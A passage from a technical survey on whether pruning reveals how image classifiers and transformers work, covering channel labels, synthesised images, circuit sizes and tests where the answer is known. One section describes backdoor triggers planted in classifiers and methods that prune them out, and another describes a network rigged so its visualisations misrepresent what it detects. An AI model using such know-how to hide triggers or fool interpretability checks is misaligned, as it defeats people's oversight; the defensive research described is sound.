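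This is much stronger evidence than a few clear feature maps, though it supports a different claim. Accuracy on the arbitrary task was barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so the experiment compares a network that learned its task with one that barely did, rather than comparing two successful strategies. The network also trained again after every round of pruning, so the original dense network may have relied on other connections too.

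### Channels with several meanings

Any short label can hide part of what a channel does. Bau and colleagues found a channel in GoogLeNet that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to white oval shapes and to jets. Their method gives each channel only its best-scoring label, and a channel that responds to something missing from the list of concepts may get no label. Top patches can also hide part of what a channel does. Hamblin and colleagues studied a channel that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. If its activation reaches 10 for terriers and 9 for cylinders, all nine of its top patches may show terriers.

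This affects how people interpret a mask. Suppose a pruned network keeps the terrier channel because the classifier needs it for cylinders. A viewer who sees nine terriers will conclude that the network relies on dogs' faces. Looking at patches from the whole range of activations, not just the top, makes this mistake less likely. The class-wise accuracy losses of Abbasi-Asl and Yu can also help, since removing the channel should lower accuracy on cylinders.

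### Can synthesised images be trusted?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a synthesised image can completely misrepresent what a channel detects, even though it isn't limited to the pictures in a collection. They added a small circuit to the final layer of Inception-V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image and sends the signal along a different path in each case. An output could then respond to feathers in photographs while its synthesised image showed a doughnut. When they did this for the whole layer at once, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

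Few people need to worry about such tampering, but ordinary networks might also process synthesised images differently from photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

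The experiment tested images synthesised for the final outputs, because the correct class of each output is known. It therefore doesn't directly measure how well synthesised images represent channels in the middle of the network. But it does show that an image can strongly excite its target while most of the earlier layers respond unnaturally.

There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about synthesised images. Suppose two channels both give 10 for the same synthesised image and 0 for the same blank one, but one gives 9 for a photograph of a dog and the other gives 1. A viewer can't distinguish the channels by their synthesised image, because it is the same for both. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations guarantees no better prediction for other inputs than the halfway value, here 5, unless one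 makes strong assumptions about the function. They recommend using such images to form ideas about a network but not to confirm them, and always alongside real examples.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), a later method, tries to make the synthesised images more natural. It adjusts each image until the activations in each channel have a spread of values similar to that produced by a set of real reference images, rather than searching for the highest activation. For a hidden channel, the references are the patches that activate it most, and the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the target channel. This weighting is meant to leave out things like the grass behind an animal, which often appears with the target but doesn't affect it.

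VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from two older methods. When Görgün and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 its own synthesised images, it assigned 99.9% of VITAL's to the intended class, but only 21% and 29% of those from the older methods. A separate model, CLIP, recognised 67% of the VITAL images, close to its 69% for real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated the VITAL images as better matches for their classes and for the patches that excite hidden channels.

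But some of this improvement is built into the method. An image made to reproduce the activations of dog photographs will tend to look like a dog, whether or not the network relies on every feature that makes it recognisable. For hidden channels, the references are again the top patches. If these show only terriers, the synthesised image probably will too, and a viewer still won't learn about the cylinders.

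## Whether pruned networks are easier to understand

If most of a trained network is unnecessary, pruning might leave a smaller set of working parts that people could understand. Most studies that test this remove single weights instead of channels. The VGG-16 layer described earlier would still have 128 channels after losing 90% of its weights, but each filter would keep only about 58 of its 576 weights. These studies can therefore show whether channels become easier to understand when they have fewer connections, but not what happens when there are fewer channels. Studies of channel pruning need the same controls, but the numerical results from weight pruning may not apply to them.

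Removing whole channels could make a network harder to understand. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) argues that extreme pruning must mix the features further, because fewer neurons have to represent them. This argument applies most directly to channel pruning, since removing scattered weights usually leaves all the neurons in place.

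### Concept detectors in a pruned ResNet-50

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret by removing clutter, harder to interpret by forcing it to compress its concepts, or neither. They trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starts and pruned them in rounds, much as Pellegrini and Biroli did. In each round, they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, then reset and retrained the rest. They then used Network Dissection, the automatic labelling method described earlier, to count the concept detectors among 2,048 channels late in the network.

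The count stayed about the same through eight rounds of pruning, which left 16.8% of the weights. The count and accuracy then both fell gradually. Detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than detectors for simpler concepts. These results favour the third possibility, at least for this measure.

Individual channels changed more than you would guess from the totals. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected some concept, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before, so about 56% of the original detectors kept their label. Some of these changes may be due to retraining rather than pruning, since the networks were retrained from near the start of training after every round. Retraining an unpruned network from the same early point would show how many labels change without pruning.

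The count covers what channels respond to but not how they are connected. A network with a sixth of its original connections might be easier to trace from channel to channel, even if no more of its channels match a concept than before.

Frankle and Bau also discuss what might happen if they removed whole filters. The network might have too little room left for intermediate concepts. Or, if the removed filters were never needed, the same detectors might remain and make up a larger share of the channels. This increase could be misleading. If 600 of 2,000 channels are detectors and pruning removes 1,000 of the others, the share rises from 30% to 60% without any channel becoming easier to understand.

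### Interpretability scores and attribution maps

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, did remove whole filters from GoogLeNet, and in other experiments removed single weights or input channels. They measured the result with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. For each channel, this automatic score uses images that activate the channel strongly and images that activate it weakly. It is high if visual similarity to these examples predicts how the channel responds to other images. The correlation between the score and the share of the network removed was only 0.092.

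This is weak evidence that pruning leaves interpretability unchanged, because some networks that were pruned without retraining also scored well, even though their accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network that mostly distinguishes colours could have very predictable channels and still classify almost at random. The score measures how well people could predict a channel's activity, which is different from understanding how the network reaches its decisions.

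Comparisons between pruned and unpruned networks need a control for extra training. GoogLeNet's accuracy rose from about 70.3% to 72.3% after it lost 60% of its weights and was retrained for 50 epochs. But the unpruned network reached 72.1% after another 50 epochs of training, so nearly all of the gain came from training. Extra training could also change measures of interpretability.

In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned individual weights from two ResNets and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. They examined the networks' attribution maps, which rate each pixel of an image by its contribution to the prediction. They measured the share of a map's total rating that falls inside the object's outline. They also selected the highest-rated pixels, as many as the object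 covers, and measured the share that lie inside the outline.

In the ResNets, these scores stayed level or rose as pruning reduced accuracy. In one transformer, ViT-B-32, scores for maps made with integrated gradients generally fell, while those for its attention maps stayed stable. Cassano and colleagues also found that accuracy and map scores improved together at 15% sparsity (the share of weights removed) for ResNet18 and 25.8% for ResNet50. However, they compared several scores at many levels of pruning, so some joint improvements could be due to chance. The pruned networks had also trained for longer than the unpruned ones.

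A map that stays on the object does not always mean that the network makes sense. For example, the unpruned ResNet50 classified a picture of a tench as "sturgeon", and its map highlighted the fish's body. As pruning increased, the prediction changed to "chameleon" and then "Komodo dragon", while the maps began to emphasise the scales and the pattern of a net. Because the scales are part of the fish, a map that marks them can score well even when the prediction is wrong. Conversely, if a network relies on the background, an accurate map should mark the background and get a low score.

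Another study, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), reports that pruning can make networks harder to understand. It extracted visual concepts from pruned networks and found that heavy pruning merged dissimilar patterns into one concept, even when accuracy held up. The study judged the concepts by eye, so the finding needs the same kind of blind comparison as the sorted filters in AlexNet.

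### Circuits in a pruned vision transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, examined connections and decisions as well as single units. (This is not the Zhang of the 2021 paper on class masks.) The main experiments used DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and the pruning method Wanda. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output.

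Zhang made four pruned models by removing 70% or 90% of the weights and training the rest for two more epochs. At each pruning level, one model trained on the correct labels and the other used distillation, which trains a pruned model to reproduce the dense model's predictions. As a control, Zhang finetuned the dense model on the labels without pruning it.

Finetuning made single units less specific to a class, and pruning offset some of that loss. For each class, Zhang took the 50 most important units in one part of the last block and measured how well each separated images of that class from others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in the dense model after finetuning, and 0.791 in the model pruned to 70% and finetuned on labels. Without the finetuned dense model as a control, pruning would seem to have caused the loss.

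The weights did become more organised. Zhang divided the units in part of each block into 12 groups, keeping strong connections within groups as far as possible. Zhang then calculated the share of each group's connection weight that led outside the group, and added up the 12 shares. The *modularity gap* is how much lower this sum is than in copies with shuffled weights. If the sum is 8.0 for the real network and 8.5 for the shuffled copies, the gap is 0.5.

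The gap doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and reached 1.03 at 90%. Finetuning alone left it at 0.27. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap at 70% was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Most of the added structure therefore lies in the pruning mask. Even the doubled gap is modest, because 12 shares can add up to as much as 12.

To find out whether the decisions had also become simpler, Zhang looked for *class circuits*, small sets of nodes that reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belongs to one class while every other node stays at its average activation. The model has 74,160 nodes, which are the activations at eight places in each of its 12 blocks. Zhang found the circuits with learned gates, like those used for other class masks, and took three precautions to make models comparable.

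First, the gates had to reproduce each model's own decisions, including its mistakes, because circuits fitted to the correct labels could learn rules the model did not use. In one test, Zhang fitted circuits to give the output for one class when shown images of an unrelated class. They succeeded on 92.9% of new images, using 19.0% of the dense model's nodes.

A second precaution concerned normalisation. Transformers repeatedly divide their activations by their spread, a step called LayerNorm. Removing nodes usually reduces the spread, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Suppose the full model has a signal of 10 for the correct class and a spread of 5, which gives 2 after division. A circuit with a signal of only 2 and a spread of 1 also gives 2, although it has lost most of the evidence. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, had shown how this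 can make circuits look too small. Zhang therefore divided by

$$\max(s_{\text{full}},\, s)$$

where $s$ is the circuit's own spread and $s_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's spread on the same image. In the example, the circuit now gives $2/5 = 0.4$.

Finally, Zhang compared circuits at equal fidelity, because a circuit can always be smaller if it reproduces its model less well. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

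$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the circuit and the model agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If a model predicts a class for 10 of 100 images, a circuit that never predicts it agrees with the model 90% of the time. Its kappa is 0, since chance agreement is also 90%. For each class, Zhang took the lowest kappa that any model's circuit reached and trimmed the other circuits to the smallest size that matched it. For "American alligator", this cut the dense model's circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

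These are the results for 100 classes:

| Model | Average circuit size (share of nodes) | Difference from dense, in points | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | – | – |
| 70% removed, distillation | 15.6% | +0.57 | 30 |
| 70% removed, labels | 15.8% | +0.75 | 31 |
| 90% removed, distillation | 15.9% | +0.84 | 35 |
| 90% removed, labels | 15.8% | +0.72 | 32 |

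The circuits in all four pruned models were slightly larger than those in the dense model, by about 420 to 620 nodes. In a separate comparison, finetuning the dense model added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Circuits for different classes shared at least as many nodes as before pruning. With or without pruning, a reader would have to follow about 11,000 nodes per class.

Counting weights instead of nodes would have given a very different impression. Pruning reduced the number of weights in the circuits by a factor of about 3 at 70% sparsity and about 9 at 90%. These reductions are slightly smaller than the factors of 3.3 and 10 that would result from removing 70% or 90% of the weights everywhere. The circuits' share of the model's remaining weights therefore rose, from 22.8% to between about 24% and 25%.

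Zhang's evidence that pruning fails to shrink the circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Without the limit on normalisation, the distilled models' circuits looked smaller than the dense model's, by 0.18 and 2.32 points, although both differences were within the margin of error. Pruned models are fragile, and may need larger circuits to withstand having nodes set to their averages. Doing this to a random 10% of nodes left the dense model with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models with about half and the 90%-sparse models with almost none. When Zhang replaced removed nodes with activations from other images, the distilled model's circuits were still clearly larger at 70% sparsity, but not at 90%.

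This fragility affects attribution maps too. One common test deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Confidence fell faster in pruned models, which would normally indicate better maps, but it also did so when Zhang deleted pixels at random. The map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.01 at 90% sparsity.

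### Networks trained with sparse weights

Sparse networks can have much simpler circuits if they become sparse during training. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

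They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. A sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes) as those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing the circuit nodes from the full model made it much worse at the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

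The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the model copies this information to the end of the text. The circuit for closing brackets measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues expected long lists to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model did start to close long lists with the wrong bracket, and so did dense models of similar ability.

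At first, these results seem to contradict Zhang's. One difference is that Gao and colleagues count edges, and a model with few weights has few edges between almost any set of nodes. This can explain at most part of the contradiction, because when Drori repeated the experiment on three language tasks and counted nodes, the sparse models still had clearly smaller circuits on two of them. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

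A more likely explanation is that the networks became sparse at different stages. A network trained under a limit on its connections can learn to do the task with few of them. Pruning removes weights after a dense network has already learned its computation, and two more epochs of training may be too little to reorganise it. Zhang proposes this explanation and suggests testing it by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. Until someone does, other differences could also matter. The language models performed narrow tasks with two possible answers, while the vision transformer had to recognise classes of photographs.

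The language circuits also had fewer safeguards. Drori found that circuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance when the normalisation was held at the full model's values. The search could also find a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to answer "is" after male names and "when" after female ones.

In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used to find the circuit always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases. These faults weaken the claim that every small circuit describes the full model, but they come from the search for circuits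 and don't show that sparse training fails.

Sparse training also requires much more computation, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model of similar ability. It therefore can't replace pruning when the aim is to save computing power.

### The classes and images that pruning harms

Anyone who hopes to find a network's important parts by pruning also assumes that the removed parts contributed little. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this assumption, as the bed channel in AlexNet showed. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) checked whether pruning harmed individual classes and images. They trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet for each level of pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training.

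For each class, they compared its accuracy with overall accuracy and tested whether the gap differed between pruned and unpruned networks. They also listed every image whose most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common one among the 30 unpruned networks. The table includes networks that lost no weights but stored each one with 16 bits instead of 32:

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a changed prediction |
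|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Not all of these changes are effects of compression. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as changed if chance would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes should count as changed even if compression had no effect. With 16-bit weights, which should hardly affect a network, 58 classes and about 2,000 images counted as changed. The figures for 30% pruning are therefore close to what chance would produce. At 50%, many more classes change than chance would explain, and at 70% and 90% the effect is clear for images too.

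After pruning, some classes did better relative to the average and others did worse, but the losses were larger than the gains. Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, so those weights seem nearly unnecessary by that measure, but the effect on some classes was much greater.

The affected images were often difficult to classify. Unpruned networks correctly classified only 39.8% of the images affected at 90% sparsity, compared with 76.75% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. The participants judged that 43.6% of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, compared with 8.9% of the others. They found the label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of the affected images and 8.9% of the others. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from images whose correct label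 is doubtful.

Pruned networks were also less accurate on damaged images. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy from 69.5% to 64.1% on images with altered brightness and from 42.2% to 25.3% on images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels. A part that seems unnecessary for clean test images may therefore be useful for other images.

Hooker and colleagues suggest that unpruned networks devote most of their capacity to unusual examples, but their evidence does not establish this. They trained the pruned and unpruned networks separately, so comparing the networks shows what sparse ones fail to learn, but not what the missing weights would have done in any one network.

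Zhang's *restoration test* comes closer to answering that question. Zhang pruned the dense vision transformer to 70% in one step and did not retrain it, so all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights that connected two nodes of the class's dense circuit to their original values. The restored weights made up about 4% of all the weights in the blocks' linear layers.

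Pruning had lowered average accuracy across the 100 classes to 70%, and restoring each class's own circuit raised it to 84%. For "American alligator", accuracy fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92%. The main measure was the log probability that the model gave to the correct class. By this measure, restoring the weights undid 93% of the total damage across all classes from Wanda and 81% of that from magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

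Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42% of the damage. Restoring a class's own circuit did better than each control in at least 98 of the 100 classes. Restoring weights chosen by their individual importance to a class undid, with the best selection method, 65% of the damage from Wanda and 66% from magnitude pruning.

Zhang also checked that the restored circuits did not make the model predict the class for every picture. Restoring a class's own circuit raised how often the model wrongly predicted that class by only 0.1 percentage points. Restoring some weights chosen by their gradients in the pruned model raised it by 60 to 88 points, so Zhang did not count them as a repair.

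The most informative control restored weights outside the circuit that came from the same layers and had similar pruning scores. Restoring the circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage from Wanda, while restoring exactly the same number of control weights undid only 8%. Two weights can therefore have similar pruning scores even though one matters far more to a particular class. Zhang tested only individual weights, but channels with similar scores could differ in the same way.

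## Testing mask readings where the answer is known

Zhang's controls exposed weights that a pruning score had missed, but nobody knows independently what each weight in a vision transformer does. To check whether removing parts leads to the right conclusion, researchers need a system they already understand. Some have planted behaviour in classifiers, some have removed parts from a simulated computer chip, and some have used networks small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

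### Hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in a network during training: the network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but gives a wrong answer when a picture contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. An experimenter who knows the trigger can see which channels respond to it, then test whether a pruning method identifies those channels using only ordinary pictures.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed an early method based on the assumption that trigger channels are dormant on ordinary inputs. It averages each channel's activation in the last convolutional layer over ordinary inputs and removes the most dormant channels first. The first removals changed nothing, because those channels responded to neither ordinary inputs nor the trigger. The next removals made the trigger less effective, and after that ordinary accuracy began to fall. By the time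 accuracy had dropped about 4%, the trigger's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a spoken-digit recogniser, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

Such a mask removes the trigger channels along with many others. The success rate fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels. Suppose 10 of 100 channels carry the trigger and a mask removes 75 channels, including all 10. Only 13% of the removed channels are trigger channels.

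Someone who doesn't know the trigger also can't tell when to stop removing neurons. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses the method as a baseline for models that handle images and text, and removes as many neurons as possible while keeping ordinary performance within 2.5% of its original level.

If the trigger activates the same channels as ordinary pictures, dormancy can't identify the channels the trigger uses. Liu and colleagues therefore added fine-tuning, which can remove the network's response to the trigger but also makes the mask weaker evidence about the original network.

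Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fit a mask instead, without any fine-tuning:

$$\min_{m} \Big[ \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi}\, \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big) \Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on ordinary pictures, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $m$ has one entry between 0 and 1 for each channel, which multiplies all of that channel's weights. The inner part of the formula finds the small changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ that increase the loss the most. In networks with a backdoor, such changes often made the network give the trigger's answer even when the trigger was absent. The outer part finds a mask that keeps the network accurate both with and without these changes, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Mask entries below a threshold then become 0 and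 the rest become 1.

Using 500 ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18, the method cut the average success rate of six backdoors from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the removed channels were necessary for the trigger to work, because the remaining channels could not have unlearned it.

The method did much worse in a later comparison. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested several methods on ResNet-18s with six kinds of trigger. Each cell gives the trigger's average success rate, then ordinary accuracy:

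| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7%, 93.7% | 99.0%, 94.2% | 99.8%, 62.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 19.6%, 93.5% | 65.4%, 94.8% | 33.4%, 58.5% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 49.3%, 89.9% | 59.4%, 84.2% | 80.9%, 36.9% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 62.7%, 93.6% | 14.5%, 87.6% | 11.2%, 53.8% |
| Their own method | 2.4%, 92.2% | 2.4%, 93.9% | 0.4%, 58.9% |

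The individual results behind the averages are close to all or nothing. On CIFAR-10, Adversarial Neuron Pruning brought three triggers below 3% and left the other three above 90%. One of the failures was a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture, a type the same method had reduced to 0.5% in Wu and Wang's experiments. The two studies used different settings, so success on one planted trigger is weak evidence of success on another.

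A low success rate also doesn't prove that a method found the right channels. The Fine-Pruning results include the effect of 50 epochs of fine-tuning, and the method in the last row fine-tunes without removing anything. In Wu and Wang's comparison, fine-tuning without a mask lowered the trigger's success rate by up to 94.6 points, though it also lowered accuracy by 7 points.

Iwahana and colleagues therefore also compared each method's choices with an answer key. For channel $j$, they measured how much the trigger $\delta$ changes the activation, averaged over pictures $x$:

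$$\text{TAC}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[A_j(x+\delta) - A_j(x)\big]$$

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning was the most consistent of the older methods at finding the channels with the largest trigger-activated change (TAC) in the last layer before the output. It did poorly on Tiny ImageNet. Yet after pruning, the trigger still worked 62.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and only 11.2% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. The method's success at finding these channels therefore did not match its success at disabling the trigger. One reason may be that the comparison covers only this layer, while the method also prunes others.

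The answer key also records only activations, not their effects on the network's answer. A better key would come from showing the network a picture with the trigger, setting one channel or group of channels back to its value for the clean picture, and checking whether the network then gives the correct answer.

### False cues

Experimenters can also plant a cue that is useful during training and misleading afterwards. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, put a three-pixel mark in the corner of 70% of the 8s in a set of handwritten digits. When every test digit had the mark, the network lost about 30% of its accuracy. Using only unmarked digits, they then scaled each channel by

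$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

where $a_i$ is the channel's activation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda = 1$, a channel that is silent on unmarked digits gets a factor of 0, and one with a mean squared activation of 9 gets 0.9. This almost completely closed the gap between marked and unmarked digits, and accuracy stayed within 4% of the original.

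The method was only partly successful on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear in some pictures of one diagnosis. Suppose a channel responds both to the patches and to a feature of real lesions. Its mean squared activation on clean photographs may still be 9, so the method keeps 90% of its response to both. If a cue shares all its channels with useful features, no channel mask can remove the cue and leave those features intact. Linhardt and colleagues did better by scaling weighted sums of channels, which can separate the two responses. This raised accuracy on pictures with patches by more than 10 percentage points, but the patches still had some effect.

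If a channel does not activate on a small set of clean pictures, that is also only weak evidence that it is harmful or idle. With fewer clean pictures, the method tended to weaken useful features that were missing from the sample. A channel that specializes in a rare class would be at risk because it seldom activates, which is also why it scores badly on the share of zeros.

The direction of a change in accuracy can help identify a false cue. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by You, Dai and colleagues (2025), a ResNet-50 learned to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds in a collection where most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Zeroing up to three channels, chosen by the size of their gradients, changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points for birds in the setting unusual for their type, but by at most 2.15 points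 for the rest.

Removing these channels lowered training accuracy on birds in unusual settings in nearly all the experiments. Test accuracy on those birds changed less, so You and colleagues conclude that the channels help to memorise unusual training pictures. If the channels detected the misleading background instead, removing them should have raised accuracy on those birds.

That fits the results better, but there may be a simpler explanation. In training, the network correctly classified only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land, compared with over 97% of the usual combinations. More of the unusual pictures were probably close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the answer. Removing random channels from the same layers, with a similar effect on the next layer, would test this.

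### The Donkey Kong transistor

Planted cues test whether a method can find the right parts, but they are less useful for testing whether people describe a part's function correctly, because the experimenter knows only one behaviour of the network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a device that engineers understand completely, the 6502 processor used in early home computers and games consoles. In a simulation of the processor, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games still started.

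Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some were necessary only for Donkey Kong, so an experimenter who didn't know the chip might call them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that happen to matter for starting only one of the three games.

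A small calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a third of all games need a certain adder. The chance that exactly one of three randomly chosen games needs it is

$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{9}$$

or 44%. With 20 games, the chance of finding only one that needs it drops to 0.3%. Testing more behaviours therefore guards against false specialists, though it doesn't reveal that the part is an adder.

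Unlike the parts of a chip, an image classifier's channels were not designed to be general-purpose, and training may produce real specialists. The chip experiment still shows that if removing a part harms one ability, that is not enough to establish that the part is dedicated to it. For example, removing AlexNet's "bed" channel hurt its recognition of bedrooms. But the label "bed" comes from the pictures that activate the channel, and it needs testing on pictures chosen to separate beds from pillows, blankets and indoor light.

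### One removal that repairs another

The effect of removing a single neuron or connection is not easy to interpret, even with complete access to a very small network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a 19-neuron network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They removed every neuron and every connection, first one at a time and then in many combinations.

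Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. Removing it with all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score. But removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal.

The self-connection is inhibitory, so it keeps neuron 0 quiet when another neuron excites it. Suppose the exciting input is 8, the self-connection contributes −6, and the best alternative action has a strength of 5. The network takes whichever action is stronger:

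| Part removed | Strength of "do nothing" | Strength of the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | Plays |
| Self-connection | 8 | 5 | Freezes |
| Self-connection and exciting input | 0 | 5 | Plays |
| All of neuron 0 | – | 5 | Plays |

These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Fakhar and Hilgetag found, in which a second removal undid the damage from the first. The self-connection is necessary only while the exciting input is there, and it provides no information about how to play well.

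Shapley values gave a different ranking from single removals. Neuron 0 came first, and the exciting connection had a large negative value because it does harm whenever the self-connection is missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag take this as evidence that single removals give a biased picture. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The intact network can work without neuron 0, but the neuron matters a great deal on average across damaged versions of the network. The rankings identified two connections without explaining the mechanism, and recordings of the neurons' activity then showed what those connections did.

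An evolutionary algorithm designed the network, which is recurrent: its neurons can feed back on themselves. An ordinary convolutional classifier has no self-connections, but one of its channels can still suppress another through negative weights. Cutting one kernel may therefore do more harm than removing the whole channel it feeds, so a kernel mask can make a connection look essential even when the classifier doesn't need the channel.

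### Trying every circuit

A mask that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only possible explanation of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how many perfect explanations a network can have. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed.

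They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed the ways to describe its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the activations. There were 536 such descriptions per circuit on average, more than 45,000 in total.

When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search left out the densest circuits. Every network had more than one description. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so a classifier with many classes might have fewer alternative descriptions than a network with a single task. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

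These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. If a circuit works perfectly and any combination of three other connections can be added without harm, it is counted as $2^3 = 8$ perfect circuits with the same core. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove many duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that choosing by size still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each part.

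Something similar happens in larger models when the search covers only a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often changed the preferred answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. So a group of neurons that passes a causal test may contain several smaller groups that would also pass.

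### A protocol for one claim

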